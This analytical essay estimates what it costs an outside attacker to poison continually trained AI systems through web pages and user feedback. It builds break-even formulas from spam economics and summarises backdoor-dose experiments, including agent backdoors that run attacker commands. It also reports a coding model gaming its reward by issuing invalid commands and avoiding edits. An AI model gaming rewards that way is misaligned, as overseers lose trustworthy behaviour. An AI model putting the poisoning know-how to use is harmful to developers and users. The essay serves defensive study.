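# The attacker economics of poisoning continually trained AI systems

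## How deployed AI systems keep learning and who can reach their data

Data poisoning means planting data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces its first use on deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images and so taught an image classifier to misread signs with stickers. Many AI products are now continually trained, meaning that their developers keep training the model after release on web pages, ratings and records of user behaviour, and a good part of this data comes from strangers.

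Poisoning a continually trained AI system for gain is worthwhile only if the changed behaviour is worth more to the attacker than it costs to get planted data into training. Both the cost and the value depend on how a piece of text or a click changes the model, and on whose text and clicks are used in training.

### From text to weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training, and the code that uses them to produce text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the usual measure of its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches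 zero. The training program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Through these adjustments, repeated over an enormous number of sentences, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of speech.

This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. Ten pages that repeat a falsehood affect the weights just as ten accurate pages do. The developer has to do any checking earlier, when choosing and filtering the data, or later, when testing the result.

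Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses huge collections of text. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, a developer trains the finished weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A different company can do the fine-tuning. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, for example, describes a coding model that the company built on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had released for anyone to use. A company that starts from another developer's weights saves the cost of pre-training, but its model also inherits the effects of the earlier training data.

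Another kind of training, reinforcement learning, uses scores instead of correct answers. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score comes from people who use the product, their reactions are also training data.

### One update cycle, at Cursor

An update cycle is one round of collecting data, training, testing and release. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published an unusually full description of its own. (SpaceX bought the company behind it in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The engineers' accounts use the old name.)

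The simpler of Cursor's two loops belongs to Tab, a model that guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put its traffic at more than 400 million requests a day. They illustrate the scoring with a reduced version of their reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

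$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that training pushes towards higher reward will therefore keep quiet unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being useful. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes account of the length of the suggestion, among other things. It worked: the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

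To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. Write θ for the weights, *s* for the state of the user's code, *a* for the suggestion, *R* for the reward and π for the probability that the model makes that suggestion in that state. The direction in which to move the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

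where *J* is the average reward. In words: for each suggestion, find the change in the weights that would make it more likely, multiply by the reward it earned, and average over all of them. Suggestions that users accepted become more likely and rejected ones less. The formula holds only for suggestions that the current weights produced. After every update the old data is, strictly speaking, stale, and Cursor has to put the new model in front of users to get fresh data. That is why the company hurries. Rolling out a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

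The engineers do not discuss how insincere acceptances would affect training. In the reduced reward, one insincere acceptance cancels three honest rejections. But 400 million requests a day, if they arrive evenly, come to between 25 and 33 million per cycle. Some of these produce no visible suggestion, and some come from users whose data Cursor is not allowed to train on, but a handful of insincere acceptances would still be vastly outnumbered.

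Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. Its cycle is longer and includes an explicit test before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the cycle around March 2026. The editor first records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction. Cursor's servers turn these responses into rewards, and the training program uses the rewards to adjust all the weights. Engineers then run the new version through tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become markedly worse at anything. If it passes, it goes out to users as the next checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Each round takes about five hours, so Cursor could ship several versions in a day.

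The gains from this were small. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes, the code that Composer 1.5 wrote stayed in the user's project 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer was still available in August 2026, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.6* help page. There seems to be no public information on whether its weights still change every five hours under the new owner.

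The Composer team reported two failures that are directly relevant to poisoning, although no attacker caused them. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits began to drop steeply, and engineers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

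Training exploits gaps in how user behaviour is converted into reward. Jackson and colleagues take some comfort that a live product exposes such tricks sooner than a simulation does, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". That argument holds when the users are genuine, but it doesn't cover someone who opens an account to send misleading reactions. Tests before release might also miss the result, because they look for a general loss of quality, which a well-made attack doesn't cause.

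### Slower cycles

Cursor's engineers called their approach unusual. They wrote that most providers train on fixed datasets or on the judgements of paid workers, and give users a new model every few months. In rough outline, the developer of a general chatbot collects a new batch of web pages, filters it, adds licensed material and data from users, trains or fine-tunes a model, tests it and releases it under a new name or number.

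OpenAI names three sources for its models: the public internet, third-party partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The public material includes forums, blogs and posts. A crawler called GPTBot may fetch these pages, but site owners can block it in their robots.txt file. OpenAI removes duplicates and filters out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information. These filters matter most to an attacker, because a planted page that looks like spam or duplicates other pages may never reach training. OpenAI does not publish how strict the filters are or when it retrains its models.

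A short training cycle gives an attacker faster feedback. Someone who feeds false reactions into a five-hour loop could see within a day whether anything had changed and adjust, whereas someone who plants web pages may wait months without knowing whether a crawler ever collected them. But a short cycle also brings in new honest data several times a day, which can make the planted behaviour fade.

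### Which providers train on their users

The big consumer chatbots now train on conversations by default. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the February 2026 policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five use consumer chats for training unless the user objects. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the last to adopt this default, in September 2025. An earlier comparison, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025), found the same default at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, some of which offered no way to opt out. Google and Meta also reserve the right to train on data from their other services. For Meta, this includes public posts and comments, according to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, so people who have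 never used its chatbot can still contribute training data.

Coding tools also train on their users' data. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has by default trained on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of its Copilot assistant. The data covers what users type, the suggestions they accept or modify, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had first tried this with Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor trains on prompts, code and editor actions only when a user has switched off its Privacy Mode. Some of the data collected by one product may also be used to train others. The newsletter handyai reported in *Model Drop* that trillions of tokens of Cursor users' interactions also went into training Grok 4.5, a general model, though a newsletter is weak evidence for such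 a large claim.

Business customers are the main exception to training on user data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* excludes ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API unless the customer opts in. GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise, and Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for Enterprise teams. These policies have sound commercial reasons but are awkward for security, because developers train on individual accounts, some of them free, that almost anyone can open, rather than on data from the customers they know best, who have signed contracts.

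If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI can train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, with storage for up to five years, and says the company separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it. This separation is good for privacy, but it may also make it harder to notice later that a hundred unusual ratings came from one person.

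At least one episode suggests that user ratings can change a major model's behaviour enough to matter. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had become too flattering, in part because the company had relied too heavily on thumbs ratings, according to Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026). Those ratings came from a very large number of sincere users, so the episode is little help in judging whether a small group could outvote everyone else.

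Providers don't disclose most of what an attacker would want to know. They write that they "may" use conversations, which permits the practice without confirming it. King and colleagues say only that the six companies "appear to" train on chats, and Christakis likewise analysed published documents without auditing the companies' internal practices. Outsiders have to guess what share of eligible conversations reaches training, how much one rating counts, and how often the weights of the big chatbots change.

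### What poisoning can do to a model

An attacker can try to degrade a model, making it worse in general, so that a coding assistant writes more bugs or a chatbot gets more facts wrong. The attacker can also try to steer it towards a particular behaviour, such as recommending one company's product or repeating one false claim, while leaving everything else unchanged. Research on image classifiers similarly distinguished untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted ones. Fendley and colleagues found this distinction too narrow for language models, because an attacker may want something that no single label captures, such as an insulting tone. Steering is easier to sell than degradation and, unlike degradation, mostly does not show up in the developer's tests or in user complaints.

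A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In early experiments on language models, the trigger was often a meaningless string such as "cf". The attacker adds the string to some training examples and changes their answers. The trained model then behaves normally unless the input contains the string. Later work used subtler triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it.

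Rare triggers also have a weakness for an attacker with commercial aims, since ordinary customers will not type them. The attacker must either get the trigger in front of the model some other way, such as inside a document it will process, or choose something people already write, like a product name. Fendley and colleagues treat poisoning with no added trigger as a separate case, in which the planted behaviour appears on a whole class of normal inputs, for example every question about a certain politician.

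The same review lists the measures researchers use to judge an attack. They include its success rate, its efficiency (how much data the attacker must poison for a given effect) and its persistence (how well the effect survives further training and defences). Any estimate of the attacker's costs has to start from efficiency, and any estimate of revenue depends on persistence.

### Changing the weights and changing what a model reads

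Outsiders can influence a model's weights in two ways, through web data and through user feedback. To use web data, an attacker publishes text where a crawler may collect it and waits for the next training run. To use feedback, the attacker uses the product and submits reactions, ratings or whole conversations that the developer will train on.

An attacker can also change a system's answers without changing its weights. Many chatbots search the web while they answer and read the pages they find. Planting pages for them to find is called retrieval manipulation. It works as soon as the search tool picks up the page, without a training run, and it bypasses both the filters on training data and the tests before release. However, it affects only the questions for which the system fetches the planted page, and the effect ends when the page disappears or a better one displaces it. Poisoning that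 changes the weights is present in every copy of the model and works even when the model looks nothing up. The developer cannot simply delete the planted claim, because no single number in the weights corresponds to it.

Agent memory is the other case. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, and chatbots with a memory feature save notes in one session and read them in later ones. A false note can mislead the system for as long as it remains, though normally only when the system is working for the user or organization the note belongs to.

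A web page that a chatbot reads today can be in a training set next year, so an attacker who pays to plant one page may influence both the chatbot's current answers and a later model's training. Data in a chatbot's memory can also reach training. Christakis points out in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that stored user profiles create new signals for training.

### The attacker as an outsider

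A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here is an outsider with money and the rights of an ordinary user. They can publish web pages, open accounts, pay for subscriptions, talk to the model, rate its answers and hire others to do the same. They can read everything the developer has published and question the released model to see whether an attack worked. They cannot change the training code, the reward or the weights, and they cannot see or edit the training data once the developer has collected it.

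This excludes what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished, corrupted model. It also excludes bribed employees and break-ins. These are serious dangers, but their costs are those of espionage and burglary and have little to do with how cheaply a stranger can contribute data.

The restriction matters when interpreting laboratory results. Many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, so the researchers can try out an attack on that procedure before they measure its success. A real outsider can't do this and must either build a stand-in model and hope that it resembles the real one, or plant more data than they think they need. Both options raise the cost of the attack.

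## How the economics of cybercrime measures an attack

Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attack can succeed. Since about 2008 a few researchers have asked whether it is profitable. Profitability helps explain why many attacks that would succeed hardly ever happen. An attacker who targets a large population has to make money on average. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), use the example of a dog's name. Someone who knows it may occasionally get into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

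Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, later wrote this condition as E{*G*} > *C* in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). *G* is the gain, averaged over failed and successful attacks. *C* is the cost of an attack, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into money. Herley argues that *C* is never quite zero, because if attacks cost nothing, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

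Neither poisoners nor spammers publish what they spend and earn, but researchers have measured a spam business from the inside. Spam also resembles web poisoning in that the attacker sends out a large number of cheap items, few of which have any effect.

### What 350 million spam emails earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) set out to measure the conversion rate of spam, meaning the share of attempts that end in a gain for the attacker. It studied Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers, that sent spam on its operators' orders. The orders (address lists, message templates, links) reached the infected machines through relays. The researchers infected machines of their own, which Storm began to use as relays, and changed the orders passing through them so that the links in the spam led to copies of the advertised websites on the researchers' servers. The same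 people would have received the spam anyway. The copy of the online pharmacy recorded what visitors put in their shopping carts and showed an error message when they clicked "Checkout", so the study counted attempts to buy rather than payments.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the bots received orders to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, or 23.8%. Nobody knows how many of those reached an inbox, but the researchers' test accounts suggest very few did. Gmail let through about seven in 100,000, and Hotmail let through none. The emails brought 10,522 visits to the site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, which is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails.

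The 28 orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million emails. The pharmacy probably kept about half of each sale, which would leave the spammer about $4 per million. At the time, a spammer who hired someone else's botnet paid a little under $80 per million, so Kanich and colleagues conclude that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to make financial sense. Since Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, they suspect that its operators were advertising for themselves and paid only for the botnet's upkeep. The researchers' relays handled roughly 1.5% of the network. Scaled up to the whole network, the campaign would have taken in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year at the higher daily rate from the days it was active.

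The pharmacy rate rests on only 28 sales, which could easily have been 18 or 38, and the paper warns strongly against using its rates in any other context. Rates varied widely even within the study. Storm also sent fake greeting cards that tried to get people to install its software, and one in about 265,000 of those emails succeeded, some 47 times the pharmacy's rate. The rates transfer less well than the method, which is to count what survives each stage and then compare the income at the end with the cost at the start.

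### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Storm could live on such poor rates because an extra email cost it almost nothing. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, built a theory on this. An attacker who attacks *N* people makes a profit of

$$P(N) = N\,Y\,V - C(N),$$

where *Y* is the yield (the share of people on whom the attack works), *V* is the average value taken from each of them, and *C*(*N*) is the total cost. In a scalable attack, doubling *N* less than doubles the cost. Bulk spam is the standard example. In a non-scalable attack, every victim takes effort, so twice as many victims cost twice as much.

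Herley used the Storm campaign to show how much these two businesses differ in reach. If the campaign just broke even, reaching 350 million people cost about $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the American minimum wage, can reach 386 people for that money. Targeting does raise the yield. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a personalized phishing email, against 16% for a generic one. But that 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to offset a competitor's 900,000-fold advantage in reach. The targeted attacker needs victims who are visibly much richer than average, which rules out nearly everyone, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

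Mass production also has a drawback for the attacker, because it lowers the value of what it produces. Stolen bank passwords are an example. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible one. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the bank intervenes. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of passwords, limits the business, and cites reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Poisoners could face a similar problem. If five sellers of the same product all poison one chatbot, they are competing for a single recommendation.

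### Why a scammer drives people away

Some frauds begin with a scalable attack and continue with a non-scalable one. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. The opening email costs practically nothing to send, but the scammer must then spend days corresponding personally with each person who replies, and most of them back out before paying.

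Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats each reply as an investment decision. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from one of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay. Writing to everybody is profitable only if *dG* > (1 − *d*)*C*, or

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}.$$

If one person in a hundred would pay, a scammer profits from pursuing everyone only when the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted correspondence. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective and leave many potential victims alone. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the payers when one person in ten would pay, but only 34% when one in a hundred would. A tenfold drop in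 the density of payers therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

On this account, the absurd story filters out sceptical people, who delete the email at no cost to the scammer, and leaves those who are unusually likely to pay. A more plausible story would bring more replies and more victims, but less profit. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country.

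There is little evidence for Herley's argument. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails people send, not the ones that succeed. Perhaps beginners who can't afford a better set-up send most of the Nigerian emails and earn little from them, while a few scammers do well with other stories. The inequality holds either way. It matters to a poisoner whenever people have to deal with each victim by hand. Such an attacker would want the planted behaviour to appear only for users who are likely to pay, whereas one who only wants a product recommended can show it to everyone.

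### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, used automated browsers to visit sites covering 98% of them, and sorted the shops they found by what they sold. They concentrated on drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, which 45 sales organizations offered through some 69,000 web domains. They then attempted 120 purchases, 76 of which received bank authorization, and traced where the money went.

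The researchers' payments went to 13 banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The spammers had plenty of alternatives for everything else. A domain name could cost less than $1 in bulk, and hosting from a provider that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account involved a bank, a card network and a payment processor, and took days or weeks to open. The researchers kept buying for four months after the study and saw only one new bank.

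They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks. Nobody had tried this on spam at the time, so the study shows that spammers used few banks but doesn't show whether they could have found others under pressure. Its measure of a defence is still useful. It adds what the attacker pays to replace the lost resource to the income lost in the meantime. By that measure, deleting a planted web page does little harm to an attacker who can put up another for a dollar.

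The payment bottleneck would stop only some poisoners. Counterfeiters need a bank willing to process their payments, but a company that poisons a chatbot to promote its own legal product already has an ordinary merchant account.

### The stages of a poisoning attack

A poisoned example has to get through a funnel much like the one that Kanich and colleagues measured.

| Stage | What has to happen | Where it enters the calculation |
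|---|---|---|
| Placed | The attacker puts an example where the developer may collect it | Placement cost *c* |
| Collected | A crawler or a product's logs pick it up | Admission rate *a* |
| Kept after filtering | It gets past the filters for spam and duplicates | Admission rate *a* |
| Learned | Training on enough such examples produces the planted behaviour | Dose *n*, success probability *s* |
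| Still present at release | The behaviour survives further training and testing | Success probability *s* |
| Met by users | Users ask questions that bring it out | Monthly gain *v* |
| Turned into gain | Some of those users do what the attacker wants | Monthly gain *v* |

Several of these quantities are products of others. If a crawler collects 40% of the planted pages and the filters keep a quarter of those, the admission rate is 10%. The monthly gain is the number of users who meet the planted behaviour, times the conversion rate, times the gain from each conversion. With 5,000 such users a month, a conversion rate of 1% and $50 per sale, it comes to $2,500. (All these figures are assumptions.)

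### What the attack has to earn

The attacker needs *n* poisoned examples to reach training. Only a share *a* of the examples placed will get there, so the attacker has to place about *n*/*a* of them, at a cost of *c* each. The attacker also pays a fixed cost *F* for skill, preparation and testing, which doesn't depend on the number of examples. Finally, the attacker faces an expected penalty *L*, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting losses from fines, closed accounts and damaged reputation.

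On the other side, the attack works with probability *s* and then brings in *v* a month for *T* months. The expected profit is therefore

$$s\,v\,T - F - \frac{c\,n}{a} - L.$$

Setting this to zero and solving for *v* gives the break-even value, the monthly gain at which the attack just pays for itself:

$$v^{*} = \frac{F + c\,n/a + L}{s\,T}.$$

The base case assumes that *n* = 250, *c* = $1, *a* = 0.1, *F* = $5,000, *s* = 0.5, *T* = 6 months and *L* = 0. The dose of 250 matches the number of documents that sufficed in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and its partners. The attacker has to place 2,500 examples, which cost $2,500, and the fixed cost brings the total to $7,500. A 50% chance of six months' income is worth three months' income, so the break-even value is $7,500 / 3 = $2,500 a month.

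Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumed change from the base case | Total cost | Break-even value per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| Fixed cost of $2,500 instead of $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,667 |
| Dose of 500 instead of 250 | $10,000 | $3,333 |
| Placement cost of $10 instead of $1 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Admission rate of 1% instead of 10% | $30,000 | $10,000 |
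| Success probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| Lifetime of one month instead of six | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Expected penalty of $7,500 instead of zero | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Halving the success probability or the lifetime doubles the break-even value, because both divide the whole cost. The dose, the placement cost and the admission rate affect only the placement bill, which is a third of the total here, so making placement ten times as expensive raises the break-even value only fourfold. For an attacker with a lower fixed cost, placement would make up more of the total, and the same change would raise the break-even value by a larger factor.

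The fixed cost is also the easiest to spread over several attacks, because someone who has learned to poison one model can reuse the skill on the next. The cost of placing the poisoned data can be spread too, since several developers may collect the same web page. The formula covers only one attack on one model, so in both cases it understates how profitable poisoning is.

The estimate can also be too low. Placing *n*/*a* examples delivers the dose on average, but in about half of all attempts slightly too few will get through. If the filters treat each example independently, the base-case attacker needs about 2,820 placements instead of 2,500 to be 98% sure of getting 250 through. The extra placements cost only $320. But filters often don't treat examples independently. If the planted pages resemble each other, a filter that catches one may catch them all, and extra copies won't help. A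 10% admission rate could then mean that all the pages get through in one attempt out of ten, rather than a tenth of them in every attempt.

Setting the penalty to zero follows Herley's 2012 model, which assumes that internet attackers face a negligible risk of arrest. That assumption is reasonable for an anonymous spammer abroad but less so for a company with a reputation to protect. If such a company faced a 5% chance of losing $50,000 (again an assumption), *L* would be $2,500 and the break-even value would rise by a third.

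### Earlier models of attackers who count their costs

Researchers studying classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", arrived at similar formulas some time ago. Most of this work is about evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input so that the finished classifier gets it wrong, without interfering with its training. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, date the economic approach to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues analysed a spam filter and a spammer as two players in a game. They criticise most later papers for ignoring costs and assuming that attackers always attack.

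Their own model gives the attacker an initial cost *I*, a cost *O* for each disguised input, a reward *R*₊ for each success and a loss *R*₋ for each failure. If a share *A* of the attempts succeeds, *m* attempts earn

$$-I + m\left[A R_{+} - (1-A) R_{-} - O\right].$$

The initial cost corresponds to *F* and includes some of the same items, such as training a stand-in for the victim's model. The loss on failure is a useful addition, because a failed attempt may teach the defender how the attacker works, and a clumsy poisoning campaign could do the same. (The model treats the defender's costs in the same way.) However, profit in this model rises linearly with the number of attempts, because each disguised input succeeds or fails independently, as each spam email does.

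*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) studies attackers who try to get past systems such as fraud detectors. Earlier research mostly required the attacker's changes to be imperceptible, which makes sense for photographs but not for bank transfers. It is unclear whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible, but it costs money. The paper therefore limits the attacker by budget, or by utility, defined as gain minus cost. A fraudulent transfer of $2,000 is worth more effort than one of $200, and Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat all attacks as equally important can be weak against an attacker who goes after the valuable ones. They also suggest reducing the gain by the attacker's expected loss from detection, which is what *L* does. A defender doesn't have to know the attacker's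 costs exactly, because a system that is secure against an attacker with low costs is also secure against one with higher costs. This is a good reason to err on the low side when estimating *c* or *F*.

Kireev and colleagues give their attacker one large advantage over a poisoner, the ability to query the classifier beforehand and use only the inputs that work. If the base-case poisoner could run such a test for free, after preparation but before placement, they would pay for placement only in the half of cases that were going to succeed. The break-even value would fall from $2,500 to $2,083. With an admission rate of 1%, it would fall much further, from $10,000 to $5,833, because placement costs more.

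### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Each spam email can produce a sale on its own, so a spammer who sends half as many emails can expect half as many sales. Poisoned examples work in combination. A poisoner who gets only half the number needed into training may achieve nothing, and one who gets in ten times that number may gain little more than one who gets in just enough. Beyond a certain point, a poisoner therefore has no reason to plant more examples, whereas a spammer can still gain by sending more emails.

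A successful attack reaches everyone who uses the model, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people that is. In Herley's terms, this is about as scalable as an attack can be. Assuming the model has 100 million users a month, the base-case attacker breaks even at $0.000025 per user, about three times what the Storm pharmacy campaign took in per email. This comparison makes poisoning look somewhat better than it is, because a planted recommendation appears only when somebody asks a relevant question. But that person has asked for advice, unlike the recipients of Storm's emails.

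Herley also calculated what happens when vulnerable people are spread over many small groups that each require a different attack. In an example with 20 groups, the attacker's best strategy reached one-seventeenth as many victims as when the same number of people were all vulnerable to one attack. A popular AI model has the opposite effect, because it exposes millions of people to a single attack.

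The poisoner has this reach but gets less feedback than a spammer. After each batch of emails, Storm's bots reported the result for every address to their operators, so the operators knew which addresses were worth keeping. A poisoner gets no such report from the developer. If the released model answers normally, the attacker can't tell whether the examples never reached training, the dose was too small, or later training removed the effect, and each problem needs a different fix.

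Spammers also average their luck over millions of emails, whereas a poisoner's income from one model is all or nothing. If the planted behaviour were worth $5,000 a month, twice the break-even value, the base-case attacker would make $22,500 on a success and lose $7,500 on a failure. The average profit would be $7,500, but one attacker in eight would fail three times in a row and lose $22,500. As Herley points out about frauds with rare, large payoffs, an attacker on a losing streak can't tell bad luck from a bad plan. People with limited money will therefore want much more than the break-even value before they start, while a large company or a government can afford to wait for a success.

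No single organization could stop a spam campaign everywhere. Kanich and colleagues found a large number of small mail domains with no effective filtering, so a campaign that failed completely at Hotmail could still make sales elsewhere. A poisoned model, by contrast, has one developer, and if that developer notices the planted behaviour and withdraws the model, the attacker loses all income from it at once.

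## What it costs to poison data collected from the web

An attacker who plants web pages must pay for *n*/*a* placements, where *n* is the dose and *a* is the admission rate. Researchers have measured the dose in controlled experiments, and in 2026 they began to measure the admission rate. There is less evidence about the price of a single placement than about either of these.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

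Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which would be unrealistically large for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran each combination three times.

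Souly's team tried to plant a simple backdoor that makes a model write normally until a trigger appears and then produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average error −log *p* per token, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than 20 times smaller.

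A second set of experiments trained a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share. Their spread across batches (the groups of examples used for each adjustment of the weights) mattered a little. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model has to be adjusted a certain number of times. Souly and colleagues don't expect poisoned examples to be this concentrated in realistic attacks.

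Fine-tuning took fewer examples. When the same researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on questions and answers, between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs were enough to make it switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 pairs or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\,n}},$$

where *N* is the size of the dataset and *n* the number of poisoned pairs. Solving for *n* shows that the dose grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *N*. To keep the success rate at 80% while the dataset grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 pairs to 100,000, the attacker needs about 17% more poisoned pairs. The exact formula deserves little trust, since others would fit nearly as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, mattered far more. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the dose from 20 pairs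 to 90.

Output in gibberish or German is easy to measure but almost useless to an attacker. Souly's team left open whether a more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that it does. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an AI agent with 4 billion parameters secretly call a tool, which means taking an action through another program. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number needed for GPT-3.5-turbo, although the models differ and *SilentCall* used a higher threshold for success, 90%. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

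Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the model learned the backdoor. A larger dose therefore makes success more likely, and a cautious attacker will plant more than the minimum. In the base case, doubling the dose raises the total cost by a third, so it lowers the expected cost per successful attack only if it raises the success probability from the assumed 50% to more than 67%.

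A backdoor from pre-training also has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared. Hu, Hu and colleagues planted one that lasted in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made the models run a command of the attacker's choosing. With a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

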